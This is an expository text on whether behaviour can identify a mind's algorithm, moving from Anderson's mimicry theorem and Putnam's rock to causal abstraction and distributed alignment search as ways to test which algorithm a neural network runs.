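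- E* = f∘E (encode the stimulus, then recode the result)
- T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹ (undo the recoding, transform, then recode)
- D* = D∘f⁻¹ (undo the recoding, then respond)

Putting them together gives

D*∘T*∘E* = D∘f⁻¹∘f∘T∘f⁻¹∘f∘E = D∘T∘E

because each f⁻¹ cancels the *f* next to it. The rival gives the same response to every stimulus. If the original theory uses T many times, the same cancellation happens between one use and the next, so the rival passes through a matching state at every step.

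Suppose a second counting device stores each running total as five times its value on the clock face. All twelve totals get different codes, and multiplying a code by five recovers the total, because 25 is the same as 1 on a clock. Each step of one in the original device becomes a step of five. To add 3 to 4, the second device starts at 8, the code for 4, and steps to 1, 6 and 11. Five times 11 is 55, which is 7 on the clock face. The device reaches the right answer in three steps, as the original does.

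A representation can serve as a rival only if it meets Anderson's requirement of "preservation of internal distinctions". A code that recorded only whether the total was odd or even would fail, because it would lose distinctions that the answer depends on, and no choice of T* could make up for that. Anderson also required that *f* and its reverse be computable, since otherwise nobody could specify the rival's processes. He considered these conditions mild, and assumed that propositions can capture all the information in a picture.

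For the rival to match response times too, each use of T* must take as long as the corresponding use of T. This is a problem if the rival actually carries out all three parts of T*, because it then has more to do in the same time. Anderson solved this by assuming that the rival works faster. He thought nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out, and that in practice one can usually find a simpler T* that does the same job.

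He illustrated this with an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. An imagery model stores the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. A propositional model stores a list of the letter's lines, their lengths, the angles between them and their orientation relative to an axis. Taken literally, T* would rebuild the grid from the list, rotate it and analyse it into lines again at every step. But rotation changes only the orientations in the list, so the system can adjust those numbers directly. If each step covers 10 degrees and takes 30 ms, both models take 180 ms to rotate a letter tilted by 60 degrees and 360 ms for one tilted by 120 degrees.

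Anderson thought it was no more arbitrary to assume that a system changes a number in small, slow steps than to assume that it rotates a grid that way, even though the system could change the number all at once. In both models, the theorist has made the change slow to fit the data.

### The exchange of 1979

Pylyshyn and the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth published replies in *Psychological Review* in 1979. In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), an earlier version of his reply, Hayes-Roth did not dispute the theorem but denied that it supported Anderson's conclusions. Among other fallacies, he charged Anderson with assuming that an invertible function connects the states of one theory with those of the other.

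A plausible pair of theories may well have no such function. A picture of a cup beside a plate has to put the cup on one side or the other, but the proposition "the cup is beside the plate" does not specify which. Someone who stores only the proposition cannot recover the picture, and may make mistakes that someone who stores the picture would not. Anderson could add "on the left" and other details until the proposition contained everything in the picture, but his theorem would then apply to a more detailed theory than the one he started with. Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model deserves equal credibility just because it can account for data that support an image model. He held that differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively.

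Pylyshyn objected that the recoded process may be implausible or take a different amount of time. The time objection is most serious when recoding time varies with the stimulus. Suppose a system stores polygons as propositions and has to convert them to a grid and back at every step, taking 1 ms per corner in each direction. Conversion takes 12 ms for a polygon with six corners and 48 ms for one with 24. If the imagery model takes 50 ms per step for both shapes, the propositional system has to complete the rest of each step in 38 ms for the simple shape and 2 ms for the complex one. A uniform speed-up can't achieve this, so the theorist has to choose a separate speed for each shape just to offset the difference in conversion time.

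Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979), and he kept the underlying idea. His 1990 book on rational analysis, *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, includes an appendix titled "Non-Identifiability and Response Time".

Anderson's 1978 paper had already conceded part of what Pylyshyn wanted by allowing that efficiency might show whether people use one code or several. His example was Interlisp, a programming language that added arrays and strings to the lists of the original LISP. Lists can hold the same information, but processing it as lists is far less efficient. Anderson found it compelling that people, too, would have separate codes for visual, verbal and abstract information. He also discussed evidence from Cooper that people match shapes equally fast however complex they are, but take longer with more complex verbal material.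 A single-code theory could reproduce this only if people held back some of their processing power when dealing with words, which he called "outrageously inefficient". But he doubted some of the evidence. In one experiment, the wrong answers for complex polygons had more corners out of place, so people could have spotted them while remembering a smaller share of the shape.

It is also unclear how much a recoded theory differs from the original. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* defines two weakly equivalent procedures as strongly equivalent if every intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other and the counterparts follow one another in the same order. The device that goes up by one and the device that goes up by five meet this definition, so they run the same algorithm in different codes.

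Anderson's theorem therefore proves less about algorithms than it may seem to. If the rival carries out T* as a single operation, it is strongly equivalent to the original. If it decodes, transforms and recodes in turn, it passes through extra states and runs a different algorithm, but it must then compensate for the extra time these steps take. Anderson noted that some people find the distinction between such matching models almost meaningless, and he agreed with them. The table device with a timer is a more serious rival, because it imitates the counter's behaviour without any states that correspond to the counter's intermediate totals.

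### Serial or parallel

Response times alone may not show whether people use a serial algorithm, which processes items one after another, or a parallel one, which processes them all at once. The mathematical psychologist James Townsend showed that serial and parallel models can predict exactly the same times, and Anderson cited his work in 1978 as another case of non-identifiability.

Suppose a person has to check two letters. In the parallel model, the person starts on both at once, and each letter finishes independently at a constant rate of 5 per second, so a single letter takes 200 ms on average. With two in progress, the combined rate is 10 per second, so the first finishes after an average of 100 ms. The other letter then takes a further 200 ms on average, because its chance of finishing in the next instant is the same however long the person has already spent on it. The mean total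 is 300 ms.

In the serial model, the person picks one letter at random, checks it at a rate of 10 per second, and then checks the other at 5 per second. The two stages again take 100 ms and 200 ms on average. The agreement extends beyond the averages. The probability that both letters are finished within *t* seconds is

parallel: (1 − e<sup>−5t</sup>)²

serial: 1 − 2e<sup>−5t</sup> + e<sup>−10t</sup>

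Multiplying out the first expression gives the second. In both models, the person finishes within 300 ms on about 60 per cent of trials, and the two letters are equally likely to finish first. No number of trials with these two letters could distinguish the models.

Changing the number of items does not show which algorithm a system runs either. In 1966, Saul Sternberg showed people lists of one to six digits and asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. Response times rose in proportion to the length of the list. Buller takes this to rule out the hypothesis that people inspect all the digits at once. The result does count against a parallel process in which each digit takes the same time regardless of the others. With the rates used above, such a process would average 200 ms for one item, 300 for two and 367 for three, which do not lie on a straight line.

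But people might check all the digits at once, sharing a fixed capacity among the unfinished ones. If the total capacity is 25 digits per second, one digit finishes every 40 ms on average, and its capacity passes to the rest. Six digits then take six times as long as one, just as they would if a person checked them one at a time at 25 per second.

The serial model can imitate the parallel one for three letters if its successive stages have rates of 15, 10 and 5 per second. The person would then have to work faster when more letters are waiting, which is odd, but the response times don't rule it out.

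An experimenter can test the serial model further by blurring one of two letters. Suppose that, in the parallel model, this halves the blurred letter's rate to 2.5 per second and leaves the clear letter's rate at 5. The first letter to finish now takes 133 ms on average, and it is the clear one on two-thirds of trials. To match this, the serial model must take an average of 133 ms over its first letter instead of 100, even when that letter is clear and the person hasn't started on the blurred one. We can reject this serial model if we assume that blurring a letter slows only the checking of that letter. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is about the process and does not come from the response times.

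### Pylyshyn's proposal

Pylyshyn wanted a theory of the mind to be strongly equivalent to the person it describes. He proposed first determining the mind's functional architecture, the set of primitive operations and other fixed resources from which the mind constructs its algorithms. In LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*, Michael Dawson says that we explain an algorithm by the primitives that make it up, and a primitive by how a physical device carries it out.

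The number of steps in an algorithm depends on which operations are chosen as primitive. Adding 9 to 2 takes nine steps if "go up by one" is the primitive, but only one if the primitive is looking up a sum in a table. Once the primitives are fixed, a theorist can no longer invent whatever operation T* requires and has to write the recoded process as a program in those primitives, each of which takes time.

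Pylyshyn's main test is relative complexity. The researcher ranks problems by the number of primitive steps a model needs and checks whether people's response times put them in the same order. For example, a child who counts up from the first number needs nine steps for 2 plus 9 and two for 9 plus 2, while a child who counts up from the larger number needs two for both. If a child takes much longer on 2 plus 9 than on 9 plus 2, that is evidence for the first procedure over the second.

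In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller argues that this test works only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. A program specifies the number of steps, but the time each step takes depends on the physical system running it. If "go up by one" could take 20 ms on one occasion and 200 ms on the next, two steps might take longer than nine, and researchers could not compare the ranking by steps with the ranking by time. Buller's condition may be stronger than the test needs, since different brain states could take equal amounts of time. But researchers still need some reason beyond the list of steps to expect the times to be stable.

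The second test is cognitive penetrability. A process is penetrable if a person's beliefs and goals can alter it in a way that makes sense given their content. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you have measured them. Knowing that the lines are equal doesn't alter the process behind the illusion, so that process could belong to the architecture. Pylyshyn argued that many models of his time failed this test, because operations they treated as fixed changed with what people knew and wanted. For example, if the speed of mental rotation depends on how fast a person believes the object would turn, rotation can't be a primitive operation.

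These tests can rule out some of the rival models that Anderson's argument allows, such as one that needs a different speed for every polygon or one whose supposed primitives vary with belief. They do not fully overcome the theorem, because the researcher also has to identify the architecture. If behaviour is the only evidence for the architecture, a theorist can recode the primitives along with the algorithm. "Go up by five" in the second code is no more sensitive to beliefs than "go up by one" in the first, so both pass the penetrability test. The serial and parallel models are a harder case because they differ in the architecture itself. Assuming a serial architecture would make the algorithm identifiable, but it would also assume the answer to the question in dispute.

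Lewis (1999), in *Cognitive modeling, symbolic*, describes how to reduce this freedom from behaviour alone by applying one architecture to many tasks with minimal changes. A model of short-term memory that explains how people repeat a list in order should also explain how they recall it in any order and how they recognise its items. Delays that a theorist added only to fit one task will probably not fit the next. A consistent recoding of the entire architecture would still fit the behaviour as well as the original, but by Buller's definition it runs the same algorithms.

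### What behaviour can still rule out

Behaviour remains good evidence against particular theories. Varma gives the example of the perceptron, a simple neural network that can learn to separate two groups only if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, can divide them. People can learn groups that no such line divides, so the perceptron can't be a complete model of human learning. A model that recoded the perceptron's states would fail in the same way. Anderson likewise argued that an experiment that refutes one model of imagery also refutes all its equivalents, and in 1978 he thought no existing model explained the full range of results.

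Anderson concluded that psychologists should stop trying to prove one theory uniquely true and look for a model that predicts human behaviour across many situations. This is reasonable advice for someone with only behavioural data, but there may still be a fact about which algorithm the system runs. Anderson himself made an exception for "decisive physiological data". If someone opened the brain and found a grid laid out like the object a person was looking at, he thought it would be unreasonable to doubt that the brain used such a grid. He did not expect evidence that direct, and thought the physiological evidence of his time was too indirect to settle the question. Researchers knew from brain damage that the right hemisphere matters more for spatial tasks and the left for verbal ones, but both might store propositions and differ only in the operations they perform on them.

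You can tell the two clock-face devices apart by opening them. One contains 144 stored answers and a timer, and the other contains a counter. This difference existed even when nobody could detect it from outside.

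## Is the algorithm level real, or only a notation for what the parts do?

A clock-face adder that counts holds a running total, raises it by one at each step, and keeps track of how many steps remain. If the algorithm level is real, the claim that a device counts could be false even if the device gets all 144 sums right.

The claim that a device counts may be empty, because anyone can describe any device as counting by choosing suitable labels for its states, so nothing could make it false. Or it may be redundant, because the parts do everything and talk of counting only summarises what they do, perhaps inaccurately. Philosophers of mind have argued mainly about the labels, and psychologists who model thought with neural networks mainly about whether the summary is accurate.

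### Putnam's rock

Newell thought higher levels were real partly because we can't find them in any system we like. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that even a rock runs every program. He was arguing against computational functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in running the right program. If his proof is correct, running a program can't be what gives anything a mind.

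Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof and replies to it. A finite automaton is a set of states with rules for which state follows which. The simplest kind takes no input, and Putnam's example just alternates between two states, A and B. His argument that a rock realises this automaton from 12:00 to 12:07 goes as follows:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
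2. Divide the period into seven one-minute intervals. Let s<sub>1</sub> be the set of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s<sub>2</sub> the set for the second minute, and so on. By step 1, these sets don't overlap.
3. Define a new state *a* as "s<sub>1</sub> or s<sub>3</sub> or s<sub>5</sub> or s<sub>7</sub>", and *b* as "s<sub>2</sub> or s<sub>4</sub> or s<sub>6</sub>".
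4. Label *a* as A and *b* as B. The rock now goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires.
5. The laws of nature, together with the outside influences on the rock, determine each change. So being in *a* causes the rock to go into *b*, and the reverse.

The same method works for any automaton without inputs. If you label the rock's states in four successive minutes 4, 5, 6 and 7, the rock has added 3 to 4 by counting.

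For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed that anything with the right input-output behaviour realises every automaton with that behaviour. This excludes a rock, which doesn't accept sums or print answers, but it is more damaging to the algorithm level than his claim about rocks. It would mean that the table device also counts and the counting device also looks up answers, so weak equivalence would be the only kind of equivalence.

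### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that an automaton's rules cover what a system would do in other conditions as well as what it did. If a passing cloud had cooled the rock at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that is neither *a* nor *b*. Step 5 obscures this by including outside influences during the following minute, which aren't part of the state that is supposed to cause the next one.

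An automaton may also have states that a particular run never reaches. A counter that has just gone from 4 to 7 would have gone from 9 through 10 and 11 to 0 if someone had entered 9 plus 3. Nothing in the rock corresponds to those unused steps. Putnam matched the rock to a trace, the record of a single run, and many different automata can produce the same trace.

Putnam had expected an objection of this kind and answered that claims about what would have happened depend on vague comparisons between possible worlds. Chalmers says his condition needs no such comparison, because it requires only that the system go into the second state in all, or nearly all, circumstances in which it is in the first. By the same standard, a force that acted only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, would not be a law of gravity.

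*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) argues that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. This may matter to someone who thinks conscious experience depends only on what actually happens. But it doesn't help explain an adder, because the trace of 4 plus 3 doesn't show why the device would print 6 for 9 plus 9.

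Chalmers then strengthens the opposing case. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that runs through a fixed sequence of states whatever the conditions) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). The rock's states can then be labelled to match any automaton without inputs. The actual run uses dial position 1, and any of the automaton's states missing from that run can be assigned to the runs that would have occurred at positions 2, 3 and so on. He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since their states follow only one or a few paths.

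An automaton with inputs can go through different sequences of states, but the problem remains. If a device records every input it receives, each possible sequence of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. A theorist can then label each physical state with the state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. Chalmers describes two machines that print zero whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, and the other first works out whether the number is prime. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine counts as implementing the second. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive but adds that "it seems that we are stuck with it", at least for automata whose states have no internal parts.

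### Relabelling the table device

The same trick works on the clock-face adders. Take the table device with a timer. For 4 plus 3, it looks up 7 at once, stores it and waits three ticks before printing it. Now define the "running total" as the stored answer minus the ticks left:

| Ticks left | Stored answer | "Running total" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 0 | 7 | 7 |

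The last column lists exactly the states the counting device would go through. The definition works for all 144 sums, including those nobody has entered yet, with the subtraction wrapping round at 12. This labelling gives the table device states that correspond to the counter's totals, which it had seemed to lack, and every transition follows the counting rules.

To exclude such cases, Chalmers uses automata whose states consist of several components, with a rule for how each component changes. A physical system implements one of these only if each component has its own separate region. The counting device meets this condition, since one register holds the total and another holds the number of steps left. The table device does not, because its "running total" has no region of its own and the theorist has to calculate it from the contents of two regions.

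Chalmers admits that this definition is slightly too lenient. A system could wrongly qualify if every component recorded the previous values of all the components. With three components, each record would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original length, so no such system could exist for long. He suggests also requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, but leaves the details open.

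The definition may also be too strict, which is a more practical problem. A computer with virtual memory moves a variable's value from place to place, so the variable has no fixed region. In many neural networks, a single value corresponds to a pattern over many units, and those units also take part in other patterns. If separate regions are essential, such networks may have no algorithm above the level of the single unit. Accepting any labelling would be too loose, because the table device would then count. Most of the difficulty in deciding whether an algorithm is real lies between these two extremes.

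Chalmers accepts that a system normally implements many automata at once, and Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement different complex automata simultaneously. Finding one algorithm in a system therefore doesn't rule out others, though each description can still be true or false of the system.

### Changing a state to see what follows

An experimenter can often find out what a system would do in another state by putting it in that state. The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this idea. Roughly, one variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Combined with Chalmers's reply to Putnam, this account gives the criterion that a level is real to the extent that changing its variables has the effects its description predicts.

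Suppose an experimenter interrupts the counting device one step into 4 plus 3, when the total is 5 and two steps remain, and changes the number of steps left to four. The counting description predicts 9, and the device prints 9. The experimenter then does the same to the table device, changing its timer from two ticks to four. It still prints 7, only later, so the counting description fails for this device.

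A defender of the relabelling can object that the experimenter changed both the steps left and the "running total". With four steps left, the total is 7 − 4 = 3, and counting up four from 3 does give 7. To change the steps left without changing the total, the experimenter would also have to raise the stored answer to 9, and the device would then print 9 as predicted.

The objection's arithmetic is correct, so intervention alone does not rule out every labelling. But the example also shows what is wrong with this labelling. The counting device produces the 9 in four further steps, whereas in the table device the experimenter has to work out the 9 and put it there, and so does the adding that the device was supposed to do. The criterion therefore needs some limit on what counts as a variable, as does the formal version that researchers now use on neural networks.

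The words "to the extent" also matter, because a description can predict the effects of some interventions and not others. Suppose that, partway through a sum on the clock-hand device, someone pushes the hand forward by 60 degrees and lets it finish its turn. The answer goes up by two, as if they had added two to a running total. If they push it by only 10 degrees, the answer stays the same, but a second push of 10 degrees makes it wrong by one. The counting description has no state that records the first push, so it can't explain why the second one matters. The description in terms of angles predicts all of these results.

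### Broadbent and the distributed model of memory

In the 1980s, approximations of this kind were central to the dispute over symbolic and network models of the mind. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had proposed a model in which storing a memory alters many connections, and each connection contributes to many memories. The psychologist Donald Broadbent published a comment on it in 1985. According to Rumelhart and McClelland's reply, *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985), Broadbent agreed that memory is probably distributed in this way but considered this a fact about implementation. By their account, he argued that psychology properly concerns Marr's top level, so psychological evidence could not bear on the model.

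Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had left out the middle level, where most psychological theories belong. Marr's top level doesn't cover how long a computation takes, how it copes with noise or which problems are hard, and these are what psychologists measure. Broadbent had also pointed out that a distributed system can't compute anything that a system with separately stored items can't. Rumelhart and McClelland thought this kind of equivalence was too weak to be useful. For example, two methods of sorting a list produce the same order, but for 1,000 items one common method needs up to about half a million comparisons and another needs only about ten thousand.

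Rumelhart and McClelland took one analogy from their colleagues more seriously. A compiler translates a program written in a high-level language such as Pascal into assembly code, which is closer to the machine. Perhaps familiar psychological theories are like the Pascal program and the network is like the assembly code, in which case psychologists might as well use the simpler description. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that the two descriptions are sure to match exactly only if the program was first written in Pascal. The brain was not compiled from a psychological theory, and most possible assembly programs are not translations of any Pascal program.

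They preferred a comparison with physics. Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory agree about most everyday objects, and Newtonian mechanics is much easier to use, but it fails in some situations. Their example from psychology was John Morton's logogen model, in which each word has its own detector, called a logogen. Seeing a word makes it easier to recognise later, but the benefit depends on how it reappears, for instance in print or in speech. To explain this, a theorist may have to give the word several logogens, and it is unclear how many. In a distributed model, two presentations of a word can produce partly overlapping patterns, and the benefit depends on the amount of overlap, so the model can have the equivalent of half a logogen.

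This is a good reason to think that logogens could be approximations, but Rumelhart and McClelland did not show that the brain works as their model does. They conceded that some models with separately stored items could explain the same data. A logogen could also be approximate and still be real. If changing the pattern for a word usually has the effects that changing a logogen should have, the logogen model is right about something in the system, just as counting is right about whole-hour pushes of the clock hand.

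### Smolensky's level between concepts and neurons

Smolensky stated the network position most carefully. He placed network models at a subconceptual level, between symbolic programs and neurons. He rejected the view that these models only implement symbolic programs that already account exactly for behaviour. He also rejected the view that they are models of neurons, because units in a typical network have no location in space and send only one kind of signal, whereas real neurons have intricate layouts and many kinds of signal. In a model that turns English verbs into the past tense, for example, the word "go" is a pattern over many units, and one unit might stand for a rounded sound preceded by a front sound and followed by a back one.

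Smolensky denied that symbolic and network descriptions are notational variants, even though a symbolic computer can simulate a network and a network can simulate a symbolic computer. He argued that the symbols in a program that simulates a network stand for activations and connection strengths, not for concepts such as "verb", so the program is not a symbolic theory of verbs. For him the issue was which level allows a complete and precise account of thought, and he thought it was the level of units.

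He made an exception for people who consciously follow rules. A beginner in physics who works through equations she has been taught is doing much the same thing as a symbolic program, so the symbolic description fits her closely, but it fits an expert's intuition only roughly. He presented this as a hypothesis, and in 1988 he thought a substantial test was at least ten years away.

For him, the right level is the highest one that has an exact description, and one can ignore everything below it when predicting behaviour. This is sensible for prediction, but exactness is too strict a test of what is real. Every physical adder fails somewhere, so by that test there would be no adders. McClamrock points out that an adding machine that overflows only at enormous numbers is still an adder, while one that goes wrong above 7 probably is not. McClamrock doubts there is a general rule for how closely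 a system must match its description.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the real algorithm of thought operates on symbols. They accepted that network models contain representations, but said the models lacked a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine as words do in sentences.

Their main argument concerned systematicity. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". We would expect this if the mind builds both thoughts from the same three symbols. If it stores each thought as a separate pattern, the link between them is a coincidence that needs explaining. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for neural networks. A network that can't explain systematicity is not an adequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it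 by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to a language of thought.

The second half of the dilemma depends on what "implementing" means. If the network follows the symbolic rules exactly, Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that the rules are the algorithm, although the network may still explain how fast people think and what mistakes they make. If it follows them only approximately, the symbolic theory is also only approximate, as Rumelhart, McClelland and Smolensky argued. The dilemma doesn't show which is true, because that depends on how closely a network's internal states behave like symbols.

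### Several algorithms, or one mechanism

McClamrock thought the exchange with Broadbent was largely a pointless dispute over whose theory belonged at the algorithmic level. He holds that a system can have several algorithmic levels, so a network at one level might carry out the basic operations of a symbolic algorithm at the level above, as the twelve-entry table can for the counting device.

This removes the conflict whenever the levels fit together exactly. It doesn't settle whether they do, which is where Smolensky disagreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn. McClamrock does say that any higher-level explanation must come close enough to what the system actually does and must not obscure the important processes with irrelevant detail.

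Mechanist philosophers are more doubtful that the levels are separate. In a 2011 paper, Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism, meaning a description of its parts and activities that leaves out some detail. On this view, to say that the adder counts is to describe its two registers and how they affect each other, without mentioning the metal. Such a sketch is true or false of the device, so mechanists need not regard an algorithm as a mere notation, but they deny that it is independent of the parts. An algorithm that no arrangement of the parts could carry out is a false description, however well it fits behaviour.

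Daniel Dennett took a position between realism and instrumentalism in "Real Patterns" (1991). He proposed that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete listing of the data. One of his examples was the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid turn on and off by a simple rule. Shapes called gliders move across the grid, and one can predict where a glider will go without calculating what each cell does, as long as nothing gets in its way. Dennett's view is realist in that such patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. But he also thought that two people may pick out different imperfect patterns in the same data, and that there might be no further fact about which of them is right.

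His proposal handles the rock well. Putnam's state *a* is defined only by a list of the physical states the rock happened to pass through, so describing the rock as an automaton doesn't make the description any shorter. The proposal works less well for the table device, because "the stored answer minus the ticks left" is a short definition that gives a regular sequence of totals. A short description can identify a regularity without identifying what produces the answer, so we have to intervene on the device to find that out.

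### Symbols in modern neural networks

Most of the evidence for mental symbols has come from what people can do. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that this evidence is now much weaker, because neural networks not designed as symbol systems can do similar things. They combine familiar elements in new ways and produce structures absent from their training data. About 67 per cent of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early large language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Networks can also learn rules from a few examples after training on many small learning problems, a method called meta-learning. In some of these tasks, people depart from the ideal rules in characteristic ways, and the networks match this behaviour better than purely symbolic models do.

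The resemblance is incomplete. A misspelling or a change in capitalisation can still change a language model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Language models learn from trillions of words, while estimates for people range from 10 million to 100 million. Griffiths and colleagues also report that networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data do not reliably generalise systematically, even with newer architectures. Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore right that a network's architecture does not guarantee systematicity. But the results count against the stronger conclusion that networks can be systematic only if symbols are designed into them.

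Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbolic systems such as grammar and logic belong at Marr's computational level, because they describe the problems that minds have to solve. Networks, in their view, belong at the algorithmic level, because they describe how minds approximate the solutions. In support, they note that networks approximate these solutions only after training on material that symbolic systems generated, including language, computer code and mathematics.

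The proposal for the computational level is reasonable, but the evidence does not yet establish the proposal for the algorithmic level. If different algorithms can produce similar behaviour, as Anderson argued in 1978, then behaviour once taken as proof of symbols can't show whether a network uses them. The fact that networks consist of numerical units doesn't rule symbols out either, since computers run symbolic programs exactly even though their transistors aren't symbols. Griffiths and colleagues say that a network might implement a traditional symbolic system, or might differ so much from one that theorists should give up symbols altogether, and they expect the truth to lie somewhere in between.

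An experiment on a network's internal states could help answer this question. Suppose a network reads "dogs chase cats", and a researcher replaces its internal pattern for the chaser with the pattern for horses before it answers questions about who chased whom. If the network manipulates symbols, it should answer as though it had read "horses chase cats", and the same kind of replacement should work for every noun and verb in its vocabulary. If symbols only approximate what the network does, the replacement should work in many cases and fail in others, and only a description of the units should explain the failures. Griffiths and colleagues note that such interventions are impractical in people. Researchers can make them on any internal state of an artificial network.

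## How can one show that a neural network runs a particular algorithm?

A researcher can test whether a network runs an algorithm by changing the network's internal state and checking whether its output changes as the algorithm's would. Causal abstraction is a formal theory of this test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also offer it as an answer to the older question of what makes a physical system implement a computation. They describe both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others. The algorithm is the high-level model and has only a few variables, such as a running total. The network is the low-level model, and its variables are the activations of its units.

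### Swapping a partial sum

One algorithm for adding three digits, a, b and c, computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. Suppose a network gives the right answer for all 1,000 combinations of digits, and a researcher suspects that it uses this algorithm. To test this, she needs an alignment map, which specifies where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is and which activations stand for which values. The inputs and the output are easy to match. For S, she might propose a group of units in the middle layer.

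She tests this map with an interchange intervention, in which she takes the value a variable has on one input (the source) and inserts it into a run on another input (the base). Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6).

1. On the base, the algorithm computes S = 3 and outputs 6.
2. On the source, it computes S = 9.
3. With S set to 9 and everything else left as in the base, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
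4. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations of the proposed units. She then runs it on the base, overwrites those units with the recorded activations, and lets the later layers finish. If the units hold S, the network outputs 12.

A network that passes this test for every base and source is called a left adder. A right adder computes T = b + c first and then outputs a + T. Both give the same answer to every sum, so one cannot tell them apart by their normal outputs.

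One swap may not distinguish the two algorithms either. Suppose the researcher mistakes the right adder's T for S. Inserting T from the source (4, 5, 6) gives 1 + 11, which is also 12. The results match only because a and c both rise by three between the base and the source. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the left-adding algorithm would still give 12, but the right adder gives 1 + 12 = 13.

Researchers therefore repeat the test over many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

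IIA = (pairs on which network and algorithm give the same output after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

If the digits are random, swapping in the right adder's T as if it were S gives the output the algorithm requires on only 6.7 per cent of pairs. Swapping in its a instead gives the required output on 10 per cent. If the middle layer holds only a and b + c, no swap there can match the algorithm on every pair. The sources (4, 5, 7) and (4, 7, 5) both leave that layer holding 4 and 12, but the algorithm requires an output of 12 after a swap from the first and 14 after a swap from the second.

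What counts as a good score depends on the task. If the output is yes or no, a meaningless swap may agree with the algorithm half the time. Geiger and colleagues discuss another problem, which arises when the score is just below 100 per cent. If a network departs from an algorithm on a single input, a more complicated algorithm with that exception built in will match the network perfectly. To say that the network made a mistake, one has to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

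The general theory asks for more than a high score on a sample of swaps. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates network states into algorithm states, and ω does the same for interventions. The equation means that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm also has a separate group of units, much as Chalmers required a separate region for each component.

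### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which such groups are easy to see. It performs a task called hierarchical equality, which is to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One unit computes the first input minus the second, and another computes the second minus the first, with negative results replaced by zero. The two units have equal activations only when the inputs are equal, so together they represent the variable "the first two are the same".

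Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own unit. Suppose a left adder's middle layer has one unit that holds S + c and another that holds S − c, and the network outputs the first. On the base (1, 2, 3) the units hold 6 and 0, and on the source (4, 5, 7) they hold 16 and 2. Overwriting the first unit with its source value gives an output of 16 instead of 12, and overwriting the second has no effect on the output. But half the sum of the two units is S, and half their difference is c. If the researcher replaces the half-sum 3 with 9 and keeps the half-difference, the units hold 12 and 6, and the output is 12, so the network does represent S, but along a direction that combines the two units.

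Geiger and several co-authors devised distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions automatically. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how it works:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates each of the algorithm's variables will occupy.
2. Start with some rotation of the layer's activations, which expresses the same state along new axes.
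3. For a base and a source, work out what the algorithm outputs after the swap.
4. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both sets of activations. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Adjust the rotation so that the network gives the algorithm's answer a higher probability. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. After many such pairs, measure the IIA on new ones.

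The quantity that step 5 makes as small as possible is

L = −Σ<sub>n</sub> log p(y<sub>n</sub> | base *n*, swap *n*)

where y<sub>n</sub> is the algorithm's output for pair *n* and p is the probability the network gives it after the swap. A variable usually needs only a few coordinates, so the search need not learn a full rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, describes DAS as learning a narrow matrix that picks out a small subspace of the activations.

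For a network trained on hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of individual units matched the algorithm but a rotation did. This is better evidence than behaviour alone. One weakness is that DAS searches for the map with the highest score, and the researcher then treats that score as evidence. Testing on new pairs guards against a map that fits only the old ones, but the match may still depend on computation done by the map rather than the network.

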